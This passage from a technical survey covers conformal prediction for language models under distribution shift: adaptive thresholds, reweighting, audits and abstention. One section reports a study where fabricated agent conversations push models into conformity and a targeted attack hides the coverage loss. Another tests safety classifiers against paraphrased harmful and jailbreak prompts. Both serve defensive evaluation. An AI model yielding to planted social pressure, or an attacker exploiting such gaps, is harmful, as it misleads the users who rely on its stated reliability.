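This is the more convincing test of CoFact because Hu and colleagues did not choose the form of the shift. But it is small and leaves out every prompt that can't be answered from Wikipedia, such as requests to write or edit text. The slow start also matters in practice, because an abrupt change in the prompt mix again leaves the estimators with few relevant prompts. Coverage could therefore dip after each change, and an average over the whole stream would partly hide those dips.

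### Adjusting the level when feedback arrives

If the system learns after each answer whether it was correct, it can adjust the threshold without estimating a ratio. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α in the quantile with a level αₜ that changes after every round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer in round t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. At a 90% target with γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the threshold for the next prompt. A success raises the level by 0.002. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses the correct answer.

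This update controls the long-run error for any sequence of prompts and scores, and the proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, the set can't miss and the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. A single step changes the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

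(average error) − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(Tγ), with t = T.

The numerator's absolute value is at most max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ, so the average error approaches α as T grows. After 2,000 rounds with γ = 0.02 and α₁ = 0.1, the average error is within 2.3 percentage points of α.

The proof does not use the calibration scores or their weights, so any weighting scheme, even random weights, gives the same long-run bound. The bound is therefore weak. A system that returned every possible answer for nine of every ten prompts and nothing for the tenth would also have 90% coverage in the long run. In claim filtering, only the upper limit on errors carries over, because a level above 1 makes the filter keep every claim, which does not count as a miss if the response contains no false claims.

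The step size determines how quickly the system recovers from a shift. Suppose the two-topic system applies the update to its original, unweighted calibration scores, and medical prompts suddenly rise from 20% to 60% of traffic. The miss rate jumps to 30%, and the level has to fall from 0.1 to 0.033 to bring it back to 10%. By the formula above, this takes about 0.067/γ misses beyond the usual one in ten. With γ = 0.02, that is about three extra misses, and most of the correction happens within 50 prompts. Coverage then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 5 points as the level reacts to individual misses. With γ = 0.005, the fluctuation is about half as large, but recovery takes around 200 prompts and 13 extra misses.

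Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 to predict share-price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of a method with a fixed level fell far below its 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis. With the update, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance. A later method, DtACI, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs many step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well.

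*CoFact* compares its method with the original update, run with the true labels, but some of the results are inconsistent with that update. With γ = 0.01, Hu and colleagues report that the update reached about 98.6% coverage on the medical answers under the gradual shift and kept only 13% of claims. An average miss rate of 1.4% over 2,000 rounds would have raised the level from 0.1 to about 1.8, and the filter keeps every claim once the level passes 1. These figures can't come from the update as Gibbs and Candès define it, so the comparison is not good evidence about either method.

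Few deployed systems get a verdict on every answer. The level update needs to know only whether an answer was a miss, so a reviewer can ignore the claims that the filter deleted. Newer methods relax the requirement further:

- *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows feedback to arrive up to D rounds late, which multiplies some constants in its guarantee by D.
- *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) needs the correct answer only with a fixed probability, as when a team sends a random sample of prompts to fact-checkers.
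- *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the system learns the correct answer only if the set contained it.
- *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with labels that are sometimes wrong.

### Adding similarity weights to the update

The level update controls the long-run error but can leave coverage poor just after a shift. Weights might help then by selecting the most relevant past scores. Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested this idea in *PromptShift-CRC*.

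1. Embed the new prompt and measure its distance to each prompt in a pool of recent ones, for example the last 768.
2. Give each past prompt a weight of exp(−distance²/h²), so that similar prompts count more. The bandwidth h sets how fast the weights fall with distance.
3. Mix these similarity weights with equal weights on the most recent prompts, for example the last 128. If the new prompt is unlike the pool, most of the weight goes to the recent prompts.
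4. Take the weighted quantile of the past scores at the current level αₜ. The infinite score gets the largest past weight, the same choice that Lin and colleagues make in DS-CP.
5. When the score of the correct answer becomes known, update the level and add the score to the pool.

The similarity weights fit the threshold to the current prompt, unlike density ratios, which fit it to the deployment mix. Opoku and Banahene also tested a simple density-ratio version that uses a logistic classifier to separate recent prompts from older ones.

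They compared these methods with the same level update applied to an unweighted window of the last 128 prompts, or a similarly short window in the other tests. A long window would have mixed up the effect of similarity with the effect of using newer data. The tests included five kinds of simulated stream and a stream of 4,000 real prompts that moved between more and less toxic blocks. GPT-2 wrote continuations for these prompts, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the miss rate over the first 150 prompts after each change of block, with a target of 10%.

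| Method | Simulated streams | Toxicity stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Long recent window, no level update | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the level update | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Short recent window with the update | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Density-ratio weights with the update | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| DtACI | 7.9% | 9.7% |

The level update accounts for most of the improvement. With it in place, the choice of weights changes the miss rate by half a point or less. PromptShift-CRC did slightly better than the short window on the toxicity stream, but so did a longer unweighted window. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at the same average threshold, PromptShift-CRC stayed within 0.55 points of the best unweighted result, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

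They then tried conditions that should favour the weights. In one test, they made the similarity weights much sharper. In another, the same kinds of prompt kept returning, so relevant older scores remained in the pool. Neither produced a consistent gain. Of 146 comparisons, two met the criterion they had set in advance, and they note that about three would do so by chance. They had written down most of their settings and decision rules before seeing the results, which makes this negative finding more credible.

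PromptShift-CRC has one practical advantage: it always did better than the worst of the five windows and about as well as a middling one. This is useful because a team can't know in advance which window it will need. The shortest was best on the simulated streams, and the longest was best on the toxicity stream.

This is partly because similar wording did not identify prompts with similar scores. On the toxicity stream, for a prompt from the most toxic quarter, the weighting gave other prompts from that quarter only 1.03 times as much weight as the rest. Sharper weights are more selective, but they cut the effective sample size from 727 to 67 and make the threshold noisier.

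Other tests left little for weights to correct. Opoku and Banahene ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on MMLU questions and used one minus the probability of the correct answer as the score. Across four broad subject groups, the median score ranged from 0.10 to 0.55, but the 90% quantile ranged only from 0.955 to 0.980, so the 90% threshold is almost the same for every mix of subjects. A stronger model could show larger differences, since its high scores might be concentrated in a few subjects.

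### When the weights matter

CoFact and PromptShift-CRC reach different conclusions about weighting because CoFact never receives feedback, while PromptShift-CRC receives it after every answer. Without feedback, only the weights can respond to a shift, and any error in them directly affects coverage. With constant feedback, the level update corrects the average error even if the weights are useless, and a recent window already adapts the scores.

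Most teams can check only a small share of answers. In the two-topic example, the level update with γ = 0.02 took about 50 checked answers to recover from the jump to 60% medical prompts, with three extra misses during that time. If the team checks only 1% of answers, recovery takes about 5,000 prompts and leads to over 300 extra misses. Weights based on topic shares can respond sooner. The topics of 200 unlabelled prompts give an estimate of the new medical share with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and an error of that size changes coverage by less than a point. While the team collects those 200 prompts, the old threshold causes about 40 extra misses. By this calculation, weighting leads to fewer extra misses than the level update if the team checks fewer than about one answer in twelve, and to more if it checks a larger share.

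This comparison favors the weights because it assumes that the topics are known and that the distribution of scores within each topic does not change. It also shows why a team might use both methods, because the weights would respond within a few hundred prompts and the occasional checked answers would slowly correct the remaining error. The density-ratio version in the PromptShift-CRC tests combined weights with feedback, but it received the correct score after every prompt, so those tests do not show how much the weights would add when labels are scarce.

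## Changes that prompt weights cannot correct

All the weighting methods so far assume that the scores for a given prompt have the same distribution in deployment as in calibration. Suppose instead that the two-topic team's traffic stays at 80% general and 20% medical prompts, but a model update raises the score of every correct answer by 0.1. General scores now run from 0.1 to 0.7 and medical scores from 0.3 to 1.1. The old threshold of 0.60 covers 83% of general prompts and 37.5% of medical ones, so coverage falls from 90% to 74%.

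The density ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 for general prompts and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for medical ones. Even a perfect domain classifier therefore gives every calibration prompt a weight of 1, so the weighted threshold stays at 0.60 and weighting recovers none of the lost coverage. The system needs a threshold of 0.70, but the old scores and the new prompts don't contain the information needed to find it.

If the mix of prompts also changes, weights correct only the coverage loss caused by that change. With 60% medical traffic and the same rise in scores, the unweighted threshold covers 56% of prompts. Exact weights raise the threshold to 0.87 and coverage to 82.5%. The remaining 7.5-point shortfall is due to the changed scores.

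### How scores change while prompts stay the same

A new model version is the most obvious change that prompt weights cannot correct, and it can lower coverage even when accuracy is stable. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five open models on sequences of new tasks and kept the conformal thresholds set before training. Over seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 21 points and accuracy by only 5. In the most extreme case, coverage for Llama-3 8B dropped from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, whereas coverage also depends on how much probability the correct answer gets when it ranks lower.

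Changing a model's inference settings can be enough to reduce coverage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* tested eight small models with 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. For one low-temperature deployment setting on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, average coverage was 90.2% when the calibration settings matched, 63.9% when they did not, and 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings. On a dataset of phone commands, average coverage fell by only a few points, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

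The template that wraps each user's question can also affect the risk of error. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a reasoning template raised the risk to 20.3%, above the limit of 10%, while the risk with a formal template was 7.8%. A domain classifier trained only on users' text would not detect any of these changes.

The correct answer to a question can also change over time. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers no longer matched the current ones, depending on the benchmark. Some of these mismatches are lookup errors, since the automated lookup was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked. One answer key still listed China as the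 most populous country. If the model learned the old fact, its output fits the recorded answer well but the current one badly, so coverage falls. If it learned newer facts, its output fits the old key badly, which makes the threshold too high and the prediction sets too large.

A different fact-checker or annotation rule can change the scores even if the model stays the same. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims from biographies and agreed on only 73% of them. If a stricter checker also rejected the claim at 0.9 in the earlier example with five claims, that one verdict would raise the response's nonconformity score from 0.7 to 0.9.

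### Calibrating on one model's claims and filtering another's

The same March 2026 paper combined several of these changes in its test of GPT-4 calibration claims. The systems it studied answer questions using a reference text, such as a person's Wikipedia page, and then filter the claims. The experiment compared two calibration sets of 50 items each. One contained GPT-4 output that Mohri and Hashimoto had fact-checked for their own study, and the other contained the tested model's answers to questions from the test pool.

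With the GPT-4 set and Qwen3-4B as the deployed model, the filter missed its target mainly when the target was high, and it missed by a large margin on competition mathematics. Some filters that scored claims by whether the reference text entailed them stayed near the target, but they deleted many more true claims. These filters did not consistently stay near the target with two other small models.

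The experiment doesn't show that the change of model alone caused the shortfall. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, while another model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the test claims. With only 50 calibration items, chance could also account for a few points.

A second experiment in the paper isolates the change in scores better. It kept the calibration data fixed and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply, even at 10% on mathematics. Weights based on the questions could not have corrected this drop, because the questions had not changed. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration responses brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then returned many more empty answers.

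### Social pressure on an unchanged question

Prompt weights also cannot correct for score changes caused by conversation context if the features leave that context out. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions, which each model answered alone. They then gave the models the same questions with a fabricated six-turn conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

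Over three runs, each with 2,000 random splits into calibration and test questions, coverage averaged 90.0% without the other agents and 73.9% with them. Every question had a score under both conditions, so Hu and Su could count how often adding the agents moved the correct answer out of the prediction set or into it. In one run, it dropped out in 19.8% of cases and entered in 3.2%, a net coverage loss of 16.6 points.

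Hu and Su argue that weighting cannot correct this. They define x as the question, because the guarantee is about questions. Every weight is then 1, as after the model update in the two-topic example. Knowing in advance which questions will come under pressure does not help, because the weight depends only on the question, and the same question can arrive with or without pressure. In their data, weights computed with this knowledge gave the same coverage as no weights.

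Including the conversation in x would turn the change into a covariate shift, and the correct density ratio would in principle restore coverage. But that ratio requires a fixed deployment distribution, and an attacker who writes the conversation can change it after seeing the team's estimate. The original calibration data also contain no such conversations, so the overlap condition fails. The team could fix that by adding some to the calibration set, but the attacker could still switch to different ones.

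This objection applies when someone chooses the context in order to cause errors. If the context consists of ordinary users' earlier messages, its distribution may be stable enough to estimate. A team can then calibrate on whole conversations and include their full text in the features.

Coverage under pressure also varied between models. With separate thresholds, it was 90% for Gemma-2-9B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. Unanimous wrong answers are an extreme condition. Coverage rose to about 94% when the other agents disagreed with one another.

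An attacker can make the damage hard to notice by targeting only some questions. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to form one predictor and applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

### Safety classifiers reweighted after an alarm

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reweighting on four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. When a monitor detects a change in the classifier's scores, the system fits a logistic domain classifier to the embeddings and clips the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage for one of the tested shifts, in which the new prompts are paraphrases of harmful prompts. The target coverage was 90%, with 300 calibration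 examples and 200 examples after the shift.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For three classifiers, the domain classifier separated the two sets perfectly and every calibration weight ended up at the lower limit of 0.1, which is why n_eff is 300.

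Better weights would not have solved the problem, because every calibration example was harmless and every example after the shift was labelled harmful. The calibration scores measure only how well each classifier recognises harmless prompts. If a prompt's text fully determines its label, the two sets have no overlap. If it does not, the distribution of labels for a given prompt may also have changed. In both cases, reweighting the harmless examples cannot supply scores for harmful ones.

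Reweighting raised coverage in Leong's experiments, but this does not show that the weights corrected the shift, because the prediction sets may have grown. Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions, which stopped the weights from collapsing. Coverage on a collection of public jailbreak prompts then rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, Leong did not measure the size of the sets, and a system with two labels can reach 100% coverage by always returning both. Larger sets could also explain why ordinary reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage on the same prompts to 98.5%, well above its level before the shift.

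### Why unlabelled prompts are not enough

Two deployments can have the same prompts and model outputs even if some correct answers have changed since calibration in only one of them. Any check that uses only prompts and outputs then gives the same result for both, although their coverage differs.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this for accuracy. Unlabelled data are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift determine how the correct answers depend on the inputs.

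Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for sets that must reach the target coverage separately for each class of answer. They construct pairs of deployments that look identical without labels but need different thresholds. Any method that reaches the target coverage in both without labels must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. The assumption of covariate shift can remove this ambiguity, but unlabelled data can't confirm that the assumption holds.

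A team can sometimes detect these changes without labels by monitoring the model's confidence, which often changes with a new model version or added context. However, the change in confidence does not show how much coverage fell, and an outdated fact or a new annotation rule may not change the outputs at all.

### A small labelled audit

To measure coverage, the team needs correct answers for some deployment prompts. In a labelled audit, it draws these prompts at random from recent traffic, has people determine the correct answers, and counts how often the system's prediction sets contain them. For claim filtering, it counts how often the filtered text contains no false claims.

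With 200 labels and 90% coverage, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. A fall to 74% would be obvious, because the sets would contain about 148 of the 200 correct answers instead of 180. The targeted attack, which lowered overall coverage to 86%, would be much harder to detect. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag a drop if the sets contained 172 or fewer correct answers, and at 86% coverage that would happen only slightly more than half the time. With 400 labels, the test would detect the attack about 80% of the time.

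Audited coverage can be low even if nothing has changed since calibration, because the threshold has its own sampling error. In the two-topic example, coverage has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across calibration samples. Combining this with the audit's 2.1 points gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The fact-checkers should also relabel some of the old calibration responses, because otherwise a difference between checkers could look like a change in the model.

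### Telling a bad ratio from changed scores

Low coverage in an audit can result from wrong weights or from a change that weights cannot correct, and Pournaderi's comparison of score distributions does not distinguish the two. *WATCH* (2025) monitors a deployed system continuously, and either changed outcomes or unexpectedly large shifts in the inputs can likewise trigger its alarm.

To separate the causes, the team can compare miss rates for similar prompts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average loss into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a similar approach, comparing outcomes on a shared distribution of inputs. For an audit by topic, the corresponding split is

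excess miss rate = Σ(qₖ − q̂ₖ)mₖ + Σqₖ(m′ₖ − mₖ).

Here qₖ is topic k's true share of deployment prompts, and q̂ₖ is its share of the calibration weight. At the current threshold, the prediction sets miss a share mₖ of the topic's calibration prompts and a share m′ₖ of its audit prompts. The first sum measures errors in the weights, and the second measures changes in the scores within topics.

The table shows this applied to two versions of the two-topic system, both with 82.5% coverage and 60% medical traffic. In one, the weights are wrong, giving medical prompts only 34% of the total weight. In the other, the weights are exact but every score has risen by 0.1.

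| Cause | Medical share of the weight | Medical misses in calibration | Medical misses in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ratio | 34% | 29% | 29% |
| Changed scores | 60% | 17% | 29% |

A random audit of 200 prompts would contain about 120 medical ones. The gap between 17% and 29% would be about 2.5 standard errors, just enough to distinguish the two causes. Sampling more medical prompts would help, provided the team weights each topic's results by its true share when computing overall coverage.

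A higher miss rate within a topic can also mean that the topic's prompts have become harder, as in the shift from colds to drug interactions. The team can check this by running the old calibration prompts through the current system. Because these prompts are fixed, any systematic change in their scores must come from the system or the labels. This check needs no new labels for multiple-choice questions whose recorded answers are still correct, but the team must fact-check long responses again. If the old prompts score as they did before, it is more likely that the topic's new prompts are harder or come with context that the old ones lack.

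## When to abstain instead of reweighting

Reweighting can only use scores already in the calibration sample. If the sample has almost no prompts like the new one, the system can abstain, which means returning no answer or handing the prompt to a person. The weighted threshold includes a built-in rule for when to abstain. Other methods choose which prompts to refuse before they compute a threshold.

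### The rule inside the weighted threshold

The threshold is infinite when the test-point mass, r(x)/(Σr(Xᵢ) + r(x)), exceeds α. Solving for the new prompt's ratio gives the cut-off:

r(x) > α · Σr(Xᵢ) / (1 − α).

At a 90% target, the cut-off is one-ninth of the total calibration weight. If the weights sum to 1,000, the system has no usable answer for any prompt with a ratio above 111. At a 95% target, the cut-off falls to about 53. Without weighting, every ratio is 1, so the rule for a 90% target becomes the earlier minimum of nine calibration prompts.

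The user of such a system gets either every option or a text with every claim deleted, so a plain refusal is better.

Suppose the calibration sample has 99 general prompts and one medical prompt, while the deployment mix is again 40% general and 60% medical. Each general prompt has a weight of 0.4/0.99 = 0.404, and the medical prompt has a weight of 0.6/0.01 = 60. The weights of all 100 calibration prompts sum to 100, so the cut-off weight is 11.1. A new medical prompt has a test-point mass of 60/160 = 37.5% and gets no usable answer, while a new general prompt has a mass of only 0.4% and gets a finite threshold.

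Coverage in this example averages about 96%, even though 60% of users get no useful information, because their sets include every possible answer and so always contain the correct one. Coverage is also less reliable for the general prompts than that average suggests, because the single medical score carries about 60% of the weight in their threshold. Depending on whether that score is low or high, the threshold covers between 76% and 100% of general prompts.

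Misses occur only on prompts with finite prediction sets. If the system refuses a share a of prompts because their sets are infinite, the original guarantee ensures coverage of only 1 − α/(1 − a) on the rest. With a 90% target (α = 0.1) and 60% of prompts refused, that is 75%.

On the same sample, the group-weighted method would answer the medical prompts because it has no infinite score, but its guarantee would fall to 90% − 60% = 30%. DS-CP replaces the new prompt's ratio with a fixed λ, which suppresses refusals of individual unusual prompts. Here λ would be 60 for every prompt, so DS-CP would refuse the general prompts as well as the medical ones.

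### How often the threshold is infinite

In *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi (2026) counted infinite prediction sets in simulations with 40 inputs, 500 calibration points, exact weights and a 90% target. Under a moderate shift (χ² = 8.5), 2.7% of the sets were infinite, compared with 37.8% under a strong shift (χ² = 517). The cut-off formula gives a similar figure for the strong shift. If the weights sum to 500, the cut-off is 56, and about 36% of deployment points have a larger ratio.

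Average coverage under the strong shift was 93.1%. All the misses were among the 62.2% of points with finite sets, so coverage on those points was only about 89%.

Clipping the weights at 20 removed the infinite sets, but coverage fell below 85% in 21% of runs, compared with 6% for the exact weights.

Some of these refusals were unnecessary because part of the shift was in directions that had no effect on the outcome, like the app greeting that makes deployment prompts easy to recognise but no harder to answer. Pournaderi therefore computed the weights from a single number, the combination of inputs that a regression used to predict the outcome. The share of infinite sets fell from 37.8% to 8.0%, and average coverage was 92.3%.

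A summary can also hide a shift that does affect the scores. Pournaderi proves that coverage with exact weights on the summary is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is how much the distribution of outcomes for a given summary differs between calibration and deployment, averaged over deployment. Before refusing many prompts, a team should check whether a smaller representation would lower the ratios without losing information about difficulty.

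### What the built-in rule misses

The rule protects the average over the deployment mix, so a small topic can pass it with very few calibration prompts. Suppose topic k makes up a share qₖ of deployment and has nₖ of the n calibration prompts. Each prompt on that topic has weight qₖn/nₖ, and the calibration weights sum to n, so at a 90% target the threshold is infinite only if nₖ is less than 9qₖ. A topic with 60% of traffic therefore needs six calibration prompts. A topic with 10% of traffic needs only one, although a single score is very weak evidence of how hard the topic is. A team that wants reliable answers on each topic has to set its own minimum, such as the nine prompts that a separate 90% threshold requires.

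The rule is also fragile when the ratios are estimated. With 1,000 calibration prompts and as many unlabelled ones, a ratio of 111 corresponds to a domain-classifier probability of 0.991. The system therefore answers if the classifier returns 0.990 and refuses if it returns 0.992, but few classifiers are accurate enough to make that distinction. For a topic with no calibration prompts at all, the true ratio is infinite, but an underconfident classifier might return 0.95, and the system would answer. Counting the calibration prompts on each topic is a more reliable test of overlap.

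*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) proves that a randomised version of the weighted rule has coverage of exactly 1 − α when the ratio is known. It removes the excess coverage by sometimes returning a smaller set where the standard rule would return every answer. In the example with one medical calibration prompt, the randomised rule would return every answer for a new medical prompt about 73% of the time and a finite set otherwise. Because the choice is random, two users with the same question could get different sets. The finite sets would also still be based on one medical score.

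### Matching the prompts that have counterparts

Instead of waiting for an infinite threshold, a system can look for the part of the deployment mix that the calibration sample supports and answer only there. KMM-CP, the kernel mean matching method from Laghuvarapu and colleagues, has a selective version that does this. Besides the calibration weights wᵢ, it chooses a selection value aⱼ between 0 and 1 for each deployment input X̃ⱼ, and minimises

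‖(1/n) Σ wᵢφ(Xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ aⱼφ(X̃ⱼ)‖².

As before, φ(x) is the feature vector. Each weight is capped at 30. The average weight must be close to the average selection value, which must be at least τ. Without this minimum, the method could get a perfect match by selecting nothing.

An input that isn't close to any in the calibration data tends to get a selection value near 0. The method drops inputs with low values, runs ordinary matching again on the rest, and computes the threshold from the new weights.

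For matching with or without selection, Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels,

|coverage − (1 − α)| ≤ C·D + 2ε + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √n_eff.

D is the mismatch that remains between the calibration and deployment inputs after weighting. C and ε describe how well the features can represent the probability that an input's score falls below a given threshold. Dropping unsupported inputs can both reduce D and raise n_eff, but coverage then refers only to the inputs that the method kept.

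The bound explains the design but is too loose to certify a system. With an n_eff of 500 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 28 percentage points. It falls to 10 points only when n_eff reaches about 3,900.

The experiments used the same five sets of molecules as before. The table gives average coverage over five runs at a 90% target.

| Dataset | Unweighted | Matching, all molecules | Selective matching, kept molecules | Share kept |
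|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 70% | 89% | 88% | 71% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 59% | 85% | 89% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins (blood–brain barrier) | 44% | 72% | 69% | 60% |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 91% | 88% | 90% | 77% |
| HIV (virus inhibition) | 68% | 79% | 88% | 62% |

With τ = 0.5, the method could drop up to half of the molecules, but it dropped between 23% and 42%. At this target, selection clearly helped on two of the five datasets. Averaged over targets from 50% to 90%, it brought coverage closer to the target on all five, and the average gap on HIV fell from 8.7 percentage points to 1.3.

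However, selective matching had an easier test because its coverage was measured only on the molecules it kept. Scoring ordinary matching on the same molecules would show how much of the gain came from better weights and how much from leaving out difficult cases. On the blood–brain barrier data, the method dropped 40% of the molecules, and 31% of the sets for the rest still did not contain the correct answer, so selection does not guarantee reliable sets for the molecules it keeps.

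Requiring a minimum share of answers can also force the method to keep inputs it should refuse. In the sample with one medical calibration prompt, general prompts are only 40% of deployment, so with τ = 0.5 the method would have to keep some medical prompts. All of them would depend on that single calibration prompt.

It is unknown whether the method would work on text, since the molecule embeddings came from the prediction model itself rather than from a separate encoder. The method also needs a whole batch of deployment inputs, and solving for the weights took 6 to 50 minutes per dataset, so it suits a team processing a backlog of documents better than one running a live assistant.

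### Refusing questions the model is unsure about

Methods built for language models usually decide on refusals by looking at the model's uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, compare the uncertainty on a new question with that on the n calibration questions. Their measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. They compute a conformal p-value:

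p = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as much uncertainty) / (n + 1).

The system refuses when p is at or below a chosen level, which Wang and colleagues set equal to α. With 99 calibration questions and a level of 10%, it refuses a new question if nine or fewer calibration questions were at least as uncertain. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the system refuses it at most 10% of the time.

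A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, computed from the other calibration questions, contains the correct answer. Wang and colleagues also present this as a valid p-value, but leaving questions out of the count can only lower the p-value and add refusals. With a 28% error rate, up to about 28% of the calibration questions could be left out. If those are the most uncertain, SConU-Pro could refuse about 56% of questions even without any shift.

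The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, with a permitted miss rate of 28%. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on psychology and tested on mathematics, the prediction sets missed the correct answer 83% of the time. After SConU removed the outlying questions, the miss rate on the rest was 15%.

The filter must have refused many questions to achieve that improvement. Before filtering, the sets contained the correct answer for only 17% of the mathematics questions. If the scores and threshold stayed the same, filtering could not have added to those successes. Since successes made up 85% of the questions it kept, the filter kept at most 20% of all the mathematics questions and refused at least 80%. Refusing that often may be right for a model that is weak at mathematics, but it would surprise a user who expected 72% coverage on mathematics.

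A high p-value doesn't show that a question resembles the calibration questions. When a model is confidently wrong, its answers have low entropy and the question passes the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which the answers to two questions can be equally varied even when nearly all are wrong for one question and most are right for the other. They suggest combining several measures of uncertainty. The test also doesn't account for the prompt's subject, so it can reject a hard question on a familiar topic and accept an easy-looking one on a topic missing from the calibration sample.

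### Reweighting and refusing together

*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) combines topic weights with refusals for models fine-tuned on one subject after another, which can forget earlier subjects. The incoming questions have no subject labels, so the method must first estimate the mix of subjects.

The method embeds the questions and assigns each one to the subject with the nearest average embedding. Some assignments are wrong, but we can measure how often each kind of mistake occurs because the calibration questions have known subjects. Suppose the method labels 80% of medical questions, 10% of general questions, and 52% of deployment questions as medical. If the true medical share of deployment questions is q, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.52, which gives q = 60%. With more subjects, the same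 calculation becomes a set of linear equations.

Zhou and Cheng divided TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, into five subjects. The estimated number of questions per subject was off by 1% to 11% on average. On the three subjects of HotpotQA, whose questions require several reasoning steps, the error was 3% to 24%. Reweighting with these estimates brought coverage close to the target on TriviaQA when one hard or one easy subject dominated.

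The refusal step uses the entropy of the sampled answers. Zhou and Cheng call a question answerable if at least one of the sampled answers is correct, and they count a refusal of an unanswerable question as a success. Let ρ be the share of answerable questions, α₀ the share of unanswerable questions that the system fails to flag, and α₁ the share of answerable questions that it wrongly refuses. The total error is then

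α = (1 − ρ)α₀ + ρ(α₁ + α − αα₁).

The second bracket adds the wrong refusals to the misses among the answerable questions that remain. If 70% of questions are answerable, the target is 90%, and α₀ is 5%, the system may wrongly refuse 2.4% of answerable questions. The method searches for the pair of α₀ and α₁ that gives the smallest prediction sets.

Even with refusals, Llama-3.1-8B needed an average of 3.7 answers per set for a 90% coverage target and 10.5 for a 95% target when the hard entertainment questions dominated. Coverage also means something different here because it includes correct refusals.

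High entropy does not mean poor overlap. The nearest-subject rule assigns every question to a known subject, so it would treat a law question as part of whichever subject is nearest. The weighted threshold also omits the infinite score, which removes the built-in refusal. A team using this method would need a separate check for questions that are far from every known subject.

### Recomputing the threshold for answered prompts

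Refusing some prompts changes the mix of prompts that the system answers, so the threshold has to fit the new mix. Let A be the set of answered prompts and Q(A) their share of deployment prompts. The density ratio for the new mix is r(x)/Q(A) inside A and zero outside it. The constant Q(A) cancels when the weights are normalized, so the team does not need to know it.

1. Fix the refusal rule before looking at the calibration scores.
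2. Apply the rule to the calibration prompts and give weight zero to those it refuses.
3. Keep the other weights as they are and compute the threshold again.

Refused prompts no longer count as successes. If the ratio is right, the set contains the correct answer for at least 1 − α of answered prompts, on average over calibration samples.

In the sample with 99 general prompts and one medical prompt, this step removes the medical score, so the threshold becomes the 90th smallest of the 99 general scores, about 0.54. General coverage then averages 90%, and the effective sample size rises from 2.8 to 99.

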